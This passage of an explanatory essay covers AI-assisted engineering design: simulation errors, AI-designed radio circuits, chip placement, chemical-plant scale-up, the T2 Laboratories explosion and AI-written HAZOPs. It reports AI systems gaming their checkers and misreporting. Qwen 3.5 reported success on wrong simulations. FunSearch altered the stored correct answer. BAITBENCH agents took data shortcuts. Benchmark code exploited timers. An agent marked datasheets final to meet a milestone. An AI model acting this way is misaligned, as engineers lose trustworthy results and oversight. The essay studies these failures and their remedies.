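An AI that relies on simulation results can also be misled by wrong ones. Starostina and colleagues returned GPT-6 Astra to the end of its first round and swapped the results between similar crowns, so that the numbers looked plausible but belonged to other crowns. GPT-6 Astra then made 18 predictions of which crowns would be most strained in its next designs. It picked a crown that the swapped results showed among the five worst in 14 predictions, and one that was actually among the five worst in only one. This is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra used the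 results, but it also means that a faulty simulation could have misdirected it.

People had written and checked the stent simulation. In a separate experiment, six language models had to write their own simulations. The task was to shape a metal bar to strain as little as possible when pulled, without using more metal or lowering the pulling force. The known best answer is a bar of even width.

Five of the six models set up the right problem in most or all of their sessions. Qwen 3.5 did so in one of nine. In three other sessions, it accepted a simulation that ran but measured something else, and reported success. One simulation had a material that couldn't deform permanently, another had a pulling force of zero, and the third had no strain. In the remaining five sessions, it never got the starting design to run, though three of those came before the team fixed a problem with how error messages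 reached the model.

Starostina and colleagues conclude that weaker models accept wrong set-ups and report success. The false reports came from one model on one small problem, so they don't show how common such mistakes are. Software can easily reject a pulling force of zero, but the wrong material is harder to catch because the stresses and strains may all look reasonable. Testing an agent on a problem with a known answer, as the team did, can reveal such mistakes before anyone relies on the agent for a new part.

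### Radio circuits that reached hardware

Some AI-designed radio circuits have been fabricated as well as simulated. At tens of gigahertz, the shape of the metal on a chip strongly affects how signals travel through the metal. Engineers normally start with familiar shapes and adjust their dimensions, but Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton starts with the required behaviour and searches through almost arbitrary patterns of metal. Simulating the electromagnetic fields for every pattern would take too long, so the group trained a neural network to predict the simulation results.

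*Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023) describes a 30–100 GHz amplifier designed this way. Its maximum output was 47–89 milliwatts across the range from 30 to 94 GHz. It converted 16–24.7% of its supply power into added signal power.

These results show that a circuit designed with an approximate, learned model can work, but not how accurate the model was. Judging its accuracy would require comparing predicted and measured values at the same frequencies. For example, an amplifier predicted to produce 100 milliwatts at some frequency might produce only 47 and still be good enough to publish.

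Princeton University (2025) says the group's designs often defy intuition but outperform traditional chips. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta says in The Engineer. An engineer can often estimate a familiar amplifier's behaviour by looking at it and notice when a simulation result is implausible, but this independent check is much weaker for a random-looking pattern.

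A full electromagnetic simulation can handle oddly shaped designs because the same equations apply to any pattern, but a neural network trained on examples may be inaccurate for them. *K-TRAIL* (Saha, Newell and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding a single small square of metal to one layout substantially changed how much signal passed through it. A network that mostly interpolates between its training examples can miss such an abrupt change and lead a design search to a layout that fails in full simulation.

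Saha and colleagues therefore use the full simulator during the search. Their system generates several layouts at once, simulates them, and compares the differences between the layouts with the differences in their results. It uses this comparison to estimate which changes would bring each layout closer to the target. It repeats the process a few times, then simulates the final candidates again. More rounds improve the match but take more computing time.

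*Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion* (Dreossi, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) describes two AI-generated filters that were made on circuit boards. One replaced a conventional filter whose gaps broke the manufacturer's rules, and the AI designed the other from the required signal behaviour alone. Two filters are too few to estimate a success rate, but this kind of hardware is relatively easy to compare with a simulation, because an engineer can connect a filter to an instrument and measure, at each frequency, the same quantity that the simulator predicted. A comparable test of the stent would have to find where its tiny magnesium struts begin to tear as a machine crimps them and a balloon expands them.

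## What goes wrong when an AI optimises against its checker?

A simulation that is accurate enough for a typical design can mislead when software uses it to choose among thousands. Without doing anything that looks like cheating, the software may pick a design because the simulation's error happens to favour it, or retry until a faulty design happens to pass. It may also find a flaw in the checker and exploit it.

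### Picking the best score

Suppose a simulator gives each candidate design a score equal to the design's true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

The highest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, and the highest of 1,000 averages 3.24. The best score therefore averages 1.54 × √2 = 2.18 with 10 candidates and 3.24 × √2 = 4.58 with 1,000.

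Quality and error have the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half of any given score. The winner's expected true quality is therefore 1.09 with 10 candidates and 2.29 with 1,000. The longer search finds a better design, but the simulator's overestimate of the winner grows just as fast, even though the simulator's errors average zero across all candidates.

This gets worse when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are much more common than a normal distribution implies. A simulator has heavy-tailed errors if it is accurate for nearly every shape but wildly wrong for a few. Suppose, for example, that 1% of designs also get 10 points they don't deserve.

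| Candidates | Winner's score, normal errors | Winner's true quality, normal errors | Winner's true quality if 1% get 10 extra points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 1.06 |

With 10 candidates, there is a 90% chance that none has the extra points. With 100, there is a 63% chance that at least one does, and it nearly always wins, however bad it is. Searching 100 designs therefore gives a worse result on average than searching 10. With 1,000 candidates, about ten have the extra points and the best of them wins, so the average result improves a little. If the errors have no upper limit and a heavy enough tail, as in a Cauchy distribution, the winner's expected quality falls back towards the average of 0 as the search grows.

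### Retrying until something passes

Many checkers give only a pass or a fail. Suppose one accepts every good design and 5% of bad ones, and 30% of an agent's attempts are good. Out of 1,000 attempts, all 300 good designs and 35 of the 700 bad ones pass, so about 10% of the designs that pass are bad.

If the task is harder and only 2% of attempts are good, 20 good designs pass along with 49 of the 980 bad ones. The checker hasn't changed, but 71% of the designs that pass are bad. An agent that keeps trying until something passes has the same 71% chance of stopping at a bad design, as long as its attempts are independent.

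The number of failed attempts is therefore useful evidence. Suppose an engineer thinks a task is equally likely to be the easier or the harder kind. A design that passes on the first attempt has a 21% chance of being bad, compared with 62% for one that passes on the eleventh, because ten failures make it more likely that the task is the harder kind. A real agent may do better by learning from its failures, but a company should still want to see the failed attempts along with the final design.

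A false-pass rate of 5% may be optimistic. *NotSoTiny* (2025) examined the tests that came with projects on Tiny Tapeout, the shared-chip service. Only about 26% of the testbenches had more than one assertion and covered at least 80% of the code. Of the AI-written designs that compiled, 95–97% passed these tests. If half of those designs were wrong, at least 90% of the wrong ones passed.

Better tests still let many faults through. *AutoVeriFix* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4, fewer than 9% of designs passed its AI-written tests but were wrong. With GPT-3.5, the figure was under 12%. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* cites a finding that 44.2% of the AI-generated designs that passed every testbench in RTLLM, a common set of chip-design problems, failed formal verification. These figures depend on how often the model's designs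 were right in the first place, so they aren't directly comparable with the 5%.

### Searching for the checker's flaws

An agent that can see why its designs failed may learn which flaws the checker fails to detect, and the share of bad designs the checker accepts then rises above 5%. If the checker accepts half of the bad designs, 54% of the designs that pass are bad, even when 30% of attempts are good.

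AI researchers call this reward hacking: scoring well on a measure without achieving what the measure was meant to capture. It doesn't require intent to deceive, because a search program that keeps whatever scores well will keep designs that exploit flaws in the checker along with good designs.

In an early example from the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly mutates the best designs so far, to configure part of an FPGA. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one without using a clock. It succeeded, but some of its cells had no visible connection to the output, and the circuit worked less well when those cells were held at fixed values. It also did worse when Thompson moved it to another part of the chip, so it apparently relied on electrical quirks of the original part. Thompson had scored every candidate in the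 same place on the same chip, so the score did not favour circuits that would work elsewhere.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a similar case from 2002. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, with a target of 25 kHz. They deliberately left out capacitors, which engineers normally use to set the rhythm. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. The circuit was a radio that used the tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplified signals from nearby computers. Each test lasted only 2 milliseconds, and the signals were steady enough over that time to score well.

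Both experiments tested real hardware, so a faulty simulator wasn't to blame. The tests failed because conditions in the laboratory differed from those of the intended use. The oscillator, for example, needed a particular computer next to it, so it would not work elsewhere.

Simulators give an AI more to exploit, because they can allow things that are physically impossible. Dharna and colleagues describe a game of hide-and-seek in a physics simulator, where AI players could push themselves along whether or not they were touching the ground. The seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it over to the hiders' shelter. The hiders found that pushing a ramp into a corner at the right angle sent it through the wall, where the seekers couldn't use it.

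A neural network that stands in for a slower simulator can also have errors that an optimiser exploits. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a network to imitate the video game *Doom*, then trained a player inside the imitation. The player found a way of moving that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming, but this worked only in the imitation, because the movements led to situations unlike those the network had learned from. The neural network that Princeton's group uses to design radio circuits could be similarly wrong about circuits unlike those it learned from.

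A checker's score can also be correct but leave out something that matters. Google DeepMind trained a controller for the magnets of a tokamak, a machine that holds hot plasma in place for fusion research. The controller kept the plasma stable, but it used coils intended for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team not to use that strategy again. They had never written a rule against it, because no human engineer would have considered it. The team then took those coils away from the controller and retrained it successfully.

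Some programs have interfered with the scoring itself. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that evolves mathematical programs, produced code that found where the computer stored the correct answer and changed it to something easier to match.

A checker that has worked against weaker systems may fail against a stronger one. Dharna and colleagues report that an agent for the game *NetHack* found a trick that earlier agents had missed, probably because it explored the game more thoroughly. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which is about training agents to write software, warns that removing the obvious shortcuts isn't enough, because agents may find unexpected ones as they improve.

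### How often do agents take a shortcut?

The 26 cases in *AI Finds A Way* were chosen because they are surprising, so they can't show how common reward hacking is. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured how often it happens on machine-learning tasks. Seven AI agents had to predict values in tables of artificial data and were scored on a public test set. Each task contained a shortcut that raised this score but didn't help on a hidden second test set.

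In one task, for example, several rows of data came from the same source, such as a single device, and the same devices appeared in both the training data and the public test. An agent could get excellent public scores by looking up a device's earlier values instead of learning the general pattern, but this method failed on new devices.

AI judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, 20.8%. Half of the runs had a rule against such shortcuts in their instructions, which lowered the average rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Most of the records showed that the agents had noticed the problem. DeepSeek V4 Pro often described the shortcut as a successful strategy.

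The shortcuts in BAITBENCH were in the data rather than in the scoring program, so they are somewhat like a flaw in a simulator's physics. But the result is weak evidence of how often an agent would exploit such a flaw when designing a bracket or a chip, because the team planted a shortcut in every task, told the agents to raise the public score, and used models that their developers have since replaced.

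Some evidence comes from software that runs close to the hardware. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), agents wrote programs to run as fast as possible on graphics chips, and the benchmark's checks rejected 14.5% of the submissions as exploits. In the most common exploit, the program calculated with less precision than the task required and then converted the answer to the required format. Other programs altered the timer or did some of their work where the timer couldn't measure it. I expect exploits like the reduced precision in physical design too, because they improve the measured quantity by worsening one that the test hardly measures.

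Training may affect how often a model exploits its checker. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. One was trained mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a score for each attempt. It exploited 13.9% of tasks, against 0.6% for the other. Their later training also differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the difference.

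### Agents that write RTL code

Agents that write chip code often see the results of the tests used to judge them. Yu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution*, describe HORIZON, an Nvidia system that edits a design, runs the benchmark's tests, reads the error messages and tries again. It passed 47.8% of the problems after one round and eventually passed all but one problem across 12 collections, though one collection took 82 rounds. The team attributes the remaining failure to a mismatch between the specification and the tests.

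Yu and colleagues warn that HORIZON may have fitted its code to the visible tests instead of meeting the specification in general. They didn't measure how often this happened, and they note that existing benchmarks usually can't detect it.

An audit in *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* found nine problems in two of those collections, VerilogEval and ChipBench, whose tests contradict the written request, so a design can pass them only by departing from the request. Two other agents, MAGE and ACE-RTL, passed between four and eight of the nine when they could use feedback from the tests. Without that feedback, MAGE passed no problems with one language model and one problem with another.

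HORIZON passed all of VerilogEval and missed only one problem in ChipBench. If it worked on the same versions of the problems, it must have departed from the written request on at least eight of the nine where the request and the test conflict. That isn't necessarily cheating, since an agent that finds such a conflict has to choose which to follow. But an engineer would want to know about the conflict, and a passing result doesn't show it.

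The benchmark problems are also much simpler than a real chip. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares judging agents by such problems to judging an aircraft engineer by paper planes.

Developers can train a model against a stronger check. *EARL* (2025) rewards a model first for code that compiles, then for the right inputs and outputs, and finally for code that a formal tool finds equivalent to a reference design. Equivalence is much harder to fake than success on a few test inputs. However, checking it requires a correct reference design, which a team designing something new usually doesn't have.

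Training for speed, power or area is harder still because the scores arrive slowly. An agent needs many scores to learn from, and the tests in HORIZON's benchmarks were mostly quick enough to provide them. But judging a circuit's final speed or power may require software to place its cells, route its wires and analyse the result, which can take days or weeks for each attempt, according to Yu and colleagues. Developers therefore often use a quicker estimate, which they can calculate early and repeatedly.

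### Does a cheap score predict the finished layout?

Google's AlphaChip, which has arranged blocks in several generations of the company's AI chips, learned from such an estimate. It places a chip's large blocks one at a time, then receives a score called the proxy cost, which combines estimates of wire length, packing density and wiring congestion. In 2021 its developers reported in *Nature* that the method could match or beat human layouts on all the main measures in under six hours.

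Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) dispute this in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. They used commercial software to finish layouts from several methods and measured the results. Human experts did better than AlphaChip, and so did simulated annealing, an older method that tries random changes and gradually stops accepting harmful ones. In these tests, the proxy cost also correlated poorly with the finished layout's quality.

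AlphaChip's developers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024). They said the critics had skipped AlphaChip's pre-training, in which it practises on other chips, and had used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience. They also said the critics had stopped training too early and tested on outdated 45 and 12 nanometre designs. They pointed out that the proxy cost had a weak but positive correlation with final quality in the critics' own data.

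The latest version of the critics' study addresses most of these objections. Cheng and colleagues used Google's own pre-trained model, raised the number of collecting processes from 26 to 256, trained for twice as long as Google's instructions suggest, and added 7-nanometre designs. Annealing and the human layouts still did better.

Goldie and colleagues report results that outsiders can't check. In a blind test at Google in 2020, AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, not counting ties. Google also used 10, 15 and then 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive generations of its AI chip. This is good evidence that the layouts were fit for production, but weaker evidence that the proxy cost is a good measure of layout quality, because Google's chip engineers presumably examined the layouts with full design tools before accepting them.

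Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Goldie and colleagues invented AlphaChip, and Kahng was the senior author of RePlAce, one of the programs AlphaChip was said to have beaten. The public comparisons favour the critics, but they can't show how well AlphaChip performs on Google's own chips.

Later benchmarks examined a simpler score, an estimate of wire length. For each connection, software draws the smallest rectangle around the points to be joined and adds its width to its height. *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (2024) found that this estimate predicts final wire length very well but other qualities poorly. Chen (2026), in *PPAPlace*, cites evidence that the estimate's correlation with final timing is close to zero. *BBOPlace-Bench* (2025) notes that including the small cells as well as the large blocks makes the estimate more realistic but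 much slower to calculate. AlphaChip's proxy cost also includes density and congestion, so these results don't apply to it directly.

A weak correlation can still be useful. If score and true quality are normally distributed with correlation *r*, the highest-scoring of 1,000 designs has an expected quality 3.24 × *r* standard deviations above average. The simulator at the start of this section had a correlation of 0.71, which gives the 2.29 in the table. A correlation of 0.2 gives 0.65, and a correlation of zero gives no improvement. Goldie and colleagues could therefore be right that the proxy cost helps, even if the critics are right that it is a poor guide.

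A more accurate score takes more computation. Chen compared estimates at four stages of the design process for ten circuits. The best compromise between accuracy and computation came after global routing, when software has planned roughly where the wires will go but hasn't drawn them. Chen used results from that stage to train a network that predicts a layout's final quality from its placement, then used it to adjust placements. On five circuits that the network hadn't seen, the worst timing violation improved by an average of 22% over the baseline, and the total of all violations by 51%.

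### Remedies

**Withheld final checks.** An agent needs some feedback to fix its mistakes, but it doesn't need to see every test. Yu and colleagues suggest giving it detailed error messages while it works, then judging the final design with hidden random tests, a separate reference model or formal checks. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a software benchmark, creates some of its test inputs only at grading time and uses different inputs to test correctness and speed, so a program can't just store the answers.

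In the harder retry example, 49 of the 69 designs that passed were bad. If an independent, hidden check also accepts 5% of bad designs, only two or three of the 49 will remain alongside the 20 good ones, and about 11% of the final passes will be bad. But this works only if the agent can't keep resubmitting. Otherwise it is retrying against a stricter checker, and each rejection gives it information about the hidden tests.

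**A second simulator.** The second check must also make different mistakes from the first. If it accepts half of the bad designs that the first one passed, 55% of the designs that pass both will still be bad. Two finite-element programs from different companies may both assume that a metal always springs back, so their agreement is weak evidence about a part that bends permanently. A model with different physics is more useful but often much slower, as with the fuller stent simulation.

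A second simulator also helps when the software picks the highest-scoring design. If its errors are independent of the first simulator's and equally large, ranking 1,000 designs by the average of the two scores raises the winner's expected quality from 2.29 to 2.65. Using the second simulator only to rescore the winner means simulating one design instead of 1,000. This doesn't improve the winner, but it gives the engineer an unbiased estimate of its quality, with an average score of 2.29 instead of the first simulator's 4.58.

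**Penalties for leaving the validated range.** Software can penalise or reject a design when its simulation goes beyond the conditions that engineers have compared with measurements. A strain limit would have flagged Tosca's stent, whose strain went far beyond the measured range. But the most original designs, including some good ones, are often outside the range too. A penalty also works only for quantities that someone thought to include. Nobody would have set a limit on radio signals from nearby computers, though testing the oscillator in another room would have exposed the problem.

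A team can restrict what an agent can change, as with the tokamak's coils. In Thaman's experiments, measures such as hiding the grader's files cut exploits by 87.7%, from about 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, and the agents completed just as many tasks. Most teams should probably start with such restrictions because they have so little downside.

Restricting the number of candidates can sacrifice more quality. Stopping at 10 designs instead of 1,000 gives up more than half of the winner's expected quality with normal errors, but very little with the occasional 10-point errors. The right limit depends on how often the simulator makes very large errors, which tests on typical designs may never reveal. A team would learn more by building or carefully resimulating some of the highest-scoring designs.

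## Why do chemical processes still need pilot plants and hazard reviews?

It is practical to build some of the highest-scoring designs for brackets and radio filters, but a company can't build ten chemical plants and keep the best one. Engineers therefore combine simulation with pilot plants and hazard reviews, in which a team looks for ways the full-size plant could go wrong.

### What a process simulator computes and what it omits

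To simulate a process, an engineer draws the plant as a flow diagram in software, lists the chemicals, and sets the feed and the conditions in each unit. The simulator solves the material and energy balances. It uses an equation of state, a formula relating a fluid's pressure, volume and temperature, to calculate how much of each mixture is liquid and how much vapour. The resulting flows and heat loads determine how large the equipment must be.

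Suppose a heat exchanger must transfer 1,000 kilowatts between two streams whose temperatures differ by 40 °C on average. If each square metre transfers 0.5 kilowatts per degree, the exchanger needs 1,000 ÷ (0.5 × 40) = 50 square metres. After some months, deposits on the metal, called fouling, might cut the 0.5 to 0.4, and the same exchanger would transfer only 800 kilowatts. Engineers usually base their allowance for fouling on experience with similar fluids, but there may be no such experience for a new process.

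Impurities can build up when a plant recycles unreacted material. Suppose 1 kg of an impurity enters with the feed every hour, and the plant bleeds off 2% of the circulating gas. The impurity builds up until 50 kg an hour is circulating, when the bleed removes 1 kg an hour, as much as enters. If the engineer left the impurity off the list of chemicals, the simulator shows none of it in any stream, and the mass balances still close.

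Simple reactor models also assume perfect mixing and include only the reactions that somebody entered. Most design simulations describe steady operation, so they leave out events such as an operator opening the wrong valve. More detailed software can represent all of this, but somebody first has to know that it matters and measure it.

### From one litre to a thousand

Suppose a chemist runs a heat-releasing reaction in a 1-litre vessel, and a company then builds a 1,000-litre vessel of the same shape. The new vessel is ten times as long in every direction, so it has 10² = 100 times the surface area and 10³ = 1,000 times the volume. The reaction releases heat throughout the volume, but the heat escapes only through the surface. Each litre therefore has a tenth of the cooling area it had in the small vessel.

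If the small vessel's walls can remove 100 watts per litre, the large vessel's can remove only 10 at the same temperature difference. A reaction that releases 30 watts per litre is therefore easy to control in the small vessel but overheats the large one. Many reactions roughly double in speed with every 10 °C rise, while heat removal increases only in proportion to the temperature difference. Heat release can then exceed heat removal by a growing margin, which engineers call a runaway reaction.

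Engineers can prevent overheating by adding cooling coils or feeding in one ingredient slowly, provided they know how much heat to expect. A 30-litre pilot reactor has about a third of the laboratory vessel's cooling area per litre, so they can see how the temperature responds before they build the full-size reactor. A pilot plant can also run for weeks on the real feed and recycle unreacted material. Fouling and impurities then have time to build up, which they rarely do in a laboratory batch that starts with clean glass and pure chemicals.

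### T2 Laboratories

In December 2007 an explosion destroyed the Jacksonville, Florida, plant of T2 Laboratories, a small company that made a petrol additive, killing four people and injuring 32. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) concludes that the company had not recognised that its process could cause a runaway reaction.

One of T2's owners, a chemist, had developed the process from old patents and run about 110 test batches in a one-litre glass reactor. The tests sometimes needed heating but never cooling. T2 then built a plant around a 2,450-gallon (about 9,300-litre) reactor. If the two vessels had the same shape, the larger one would have only about a twenty-first of the glass reactor's cooling area per litre.

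In the step that later failed, molten sodium reacted with an organic chemical in a solvent and released heat. The owner's tests never went above 193 °C. After the accident, a laboratory heated the same recipe in sealed test cells for the Board. Above 199 °C, the sodium also reacted with the solvent, far more violently. The temperature rose at 1,300 °C per minute, and the cells burst.

The full-size plant showed warning signs after it started up in 2004. The first batch heated up unexpectedly, so T2 added cooling to that step. The reaction in the fifth batch ran out of control, and the tenth batch also got hotter than expected. T2 changed the recipe for each of the first ten batches, which made it hard to isolate the cause. It announced a successful start-up after the eleventh. In 2005 it made the batches a third larger, and the Board found no record of any new analysis.

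During the 175th batch, the cooling failed. The cooling system had no backup, so a single stuck valve or blocked pipe could disable it. The reactor had a rupture disk, a plate that bursts to release pressure, but the other owner had sized it for the hydrogen that the process gave off in normal operation. The disk burst at 400 pounds per square inch (psi). The Board calculated that a vent set at that pressure probably couldn't have saved the reactor once the solvent reaction began, however large the vent was. A disk that burst at 75 psi would probably have let the liquid boil off earlier and carry the heat away.

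The 174 earlier batches provided limited evidence of safety because they mostly tested the reactor with its cooling working. A pilot plant run the same way might not have revealed the danger either. A simulation of the intended reaction would have missed it because nobody knew to include the reaction with the solvent. An AI designer relying on the literature would probably have missed it too, since the Board's own search found little beyond the patents and nothing on the reactivity hazards. The danger was revealed by a small test that deliberately went beyond normal conditions.

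### How far new plants fell short

More often, an unforeseen problem causes a plant to produce less than it was designed to. In Merrow and colleagues' RAND study of pioneer plants, production averaged 72% of design capacity in the second six months after start-up. The nine plants whose steps had all been used commercially before averaged 94%, and those with at least one new step averaged 66%.

RAND's team was surprised by how much the source of the material and energy balances mattered. Engineers had based some balances on data from earlier plants and calculated others from theory, as a process simulator does. Plants with more calculated balances tended to perform worse, even when they had the same number of new steps. The team fitted this formula to 43 plants:

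Production (% of design) = 85.8 − 9.7*N* + 0.33*B* − 4.1*W* − 17.9*S*

Here *N* is the number of new steps, and *B* is the percentage of the balances that came from earlier plants. *W* rates the difficulty of waste handling during development from 0 to 5, and *S* is 1 if the plant mainly processes solids and 0 otherwise.

For a plant that processes liquids, with two new steps and a waste rating of 2, the formula predicts 85% of design capacity if 80% of its balances come from earlier plants, and 65% if only 20% do. For a solids plant with the same values as the second case, it predicts 47%.

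The formula accounts for about 90% of the variation among the 43 plants. It would probably do worse on other plants, because RAND chose the four factors from a long list using the same data. Calculated balances may also partly reflect where in the plant the new units are. If the first unit is new, nobody has measurements of what will flow into the units after it. The penalty for calculated balances may be smaller with today's software.

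Merrow and colleagues found that companies often introduced several new steps at once when they could have tried each one separately. They advise against this unless the expected return is very high or the plant serves as a test for later ones. An AI agent that optimises a simulated process could easily make the same mistake, because the simulation doesn't penalise untried steps.

### A HAZOP on one pipe

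A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured search for what could go wrong outside normal operation. A team with different specialities goes through the piping and instrumentation diagram (P&ID), which shows the plant's pipes, valves and instruments, one section at a time. *PHAs* (Miller and Lakhani, 2025) describes the method as qualitative, so it identifies hazards without calculating, for example, how hot a reactor would get.

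Suppose the team is studying the pipe that carries cooling water to the jacket around a reactor like T2's. It first writes down what the pipe should do, such as deliver 50 litres a minute whenever the mixture is above 180 °C. It then combines guide words with the flow to identify possible departures, and asks what could cause each one.

| Guide word | Possible cause | Consequence | Existing protection | Action |
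|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | The supply valve sticks shut | The reactor overheats and may run away | Temperature alarm | Add a backup supply; test how hot the mixture can get |
| Less flow | Mineral scale narrows the pipe | Cooling can't keep up when the reaction is fastest | Temperature alarm | Install a flow meter; inspect the pipe for scale |
| Reverse flow | The drain valve on the same pipe sticks open | Water runs out of the jacket, and the reactor overheats | Temperature alarm | Give the drain its own pipe; add a sensor to its valve |

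The team judges how bad each consequence would be if no protection worked, then decides whether the existing protections are enough. It assigns each action to a named person. It then moves on to other guide words, other properties such as temperature and pressure, and the next pipe.

The causes in the table are all weaknesses that the Board found in T2's cooling system. In this example, the temperature alarm is the only protection in each row, so a single faulty thermometer could remove the protection against all three causes. A team might miss this if it considered each row separately.

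One of T2's design consultants had pointed out the need for a HAZOP, but the Board found no evidence that T2 ever did one. A HAZOP team wouldn't have known about the solvent reaction either, but it would have had to ask what happens without cooling. Nobody could have answered that from the diagram. The Board thinks a thorough study would probably have led T2 to test the reaction and examine the limits of its cooling and pressure relief.

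### AI agents that design processes

AI agents can already do much of the work of setting up a simulation. *Sketch2Simulation* (2026) describes agents that turn a process diagram into a connected model in Aspen HYSYS, a commercial simulator. In *Context is all you need* (2026), one agent plans a process unit by unit and another writes it as code for the Chemasim simulator. The agent in *Large Language Model Agent for User-friendly Chemical Process Simulations* (2026) analysed and built models of simple processes, including a water–methanol separation. The evaluation was qualitative, so it doesn't give an error rate.

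Agents can also choose a process's operating limits. *LLM-guided Chemical Process Optimization with a Multi-Agent Approach* (2025) describes agents that did this for a simulated toluene process from a minimal description, then optimised the process within those limits. The results were competitive with standard optimisation methods. But a language model bases such limits on what it has learned, so it could miss one like T2's safe temperature limit, which depended on a reaction that wasn't in the literature.

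In *ChemE-as-Code* (Schweidtmann, 2026), agents running Claude Opus 5.5 worked from a written brief to design a plant that would make 1,500 tonnes of ammonia a day from natural gas. In about 28 hours, they produced a simulation, piping and instrumentation diagrams, equipment datasheets, a three-dimensional layout, and a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). Model fees for the design sessions were $224.

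The simulation reached a solution, but for several reactors and separators the agents had specified how much would react or separate. It can therefore show what the plant would make only if those units perform as assumed, and it doesn't test whether they will. The agents also couldn't run the recommended equations of state for the high-pressure loop and used a simpler one. Other sessions of the same model reviewed the work and sent it back 13 times. They found, for example, that the designers had sized equipment in the 150-bar loop using heat-transfer figures for gases near atmospheric pressure.

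Schweidtmann's software checks the design files against 466 rules, and it reported no errors and 268 warnings for the finished design. To see what the rules missed, Schweidtmann planted faults in copies of the files. The checks caught all 19 faults written with knowledge of the rules. A separate AI session then wrote 12 more without seeing the rules, and the checks identified only four.

The checks identified, for example, an emergency shutdown that shared a sensor with the control system it was meant to back up. But they reported only that something had changed when a relief valve was set to open above its vessel's design pressure or a drum at −33 °C was specified in plain carbon steel. They missed a valve that would now open if its power or air supply failed. These last three faults could be dangerous in a real plant.

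In another test, an agent had to raise the plant's capacity by 20%. In 49 minutes it updated the flows, the simulation and many of the datasheets, and the checks again found no errors. But it hadn't changed the pipes or the layout. With 20% more flow, the fluid in the same pipe moves 20% faster and loses about 44% more pressure to friction. The agent calculated that 36 pipes exceeded their design velocities, but the checks missed this because no rule compared flow with pipe size. The agent reported the problem and listed the equipment that needed resizing. It was working to a tight budget, which may partly explain why it didn't make those changes.

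An agent also marked some datasheets as final so that they would count towards a project milestone. This is a small case of reward hacking, and a reviewing agent caught it.

Several of the plant's figures, such as its energy use, are close to published values for ammonia plants. That is mildly reassuring, although one of the design agents had opened the reference document containing some of those values. Making ammonia from natural gas is also among the best-documented processes in chemical engineering. Schweidtmann expects new processes to be harder because their designers lack measured data and the rules reflect established practice. No independent engineer has reviewed the design.

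### AI agents that carry out HAZOPs

The HAZOP for the ammonia plant cost about $12 in model fees, including the AI reviews. In one scenario, a temperature sensor on a furnace reads too low, so the control system burns more fuel and the tubes overheat until they rupture. The agents listed the high-temperature alarm but did not count it as a safeguard, because it relied on the same faulty sensor. They proposed an independent shutdown instead. The reasoning is sound, but no HAZOP team has gone through the worksheet, so nobody knows how many hazards it misses.

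Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, compared AI-written HAZOP worksheets with one prepared by experts. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same P&ID and instructions. All four scored above 86% on a measure of similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of the models' scenarios were valid.

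High similarity and low validity can easily occur together. "The valve sticks open, so the pressure rises" differs by one word from "The valve sticks shut, so the pressure rises", but at a given valve one may be right and the other nonsense. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. At the validity rates in the study, a worksheet that long would contain 7 to 13 valid scenarios, and an engineer would have to find them among the rest. The validity rate also doesn't measure omissions, so a worksheet could contain only valid scenarios and still leave out the one that destroys the plant.

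Most of the protections the models suggested were procedures for people to follow. Relying on these is a weakness because, unlike a rupture disk with the right setting, they work only if people remember them. T2's earlier operating procedures included an instruction to open the water valves fully if cooling failed, but the version in use in 2007 had no instructions for that emergency.

The models that Lee and colleagues tested are several generations old, and newer ones may well do better. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, tried more elaborate prompts on a portable water-treatment system and had experts on that system review the results for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. They present the method as support for the early stages of a HAZOP. A better test of what AI misses would use plants with known accidents or deliberately added hazards, and count how many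 of these the model identifies before it is shown the answers.

### A-Lab and the reading of results

People or software must interpret the measurements from pilot plants and laboratory tests. A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, used robots to try to make inorganic compounds that computer calculations had predicted. It also used software to identify the products by X-ray diffraction, which measures how a crystal scatters X-rays and so gives clues to how its atoms are arranged.

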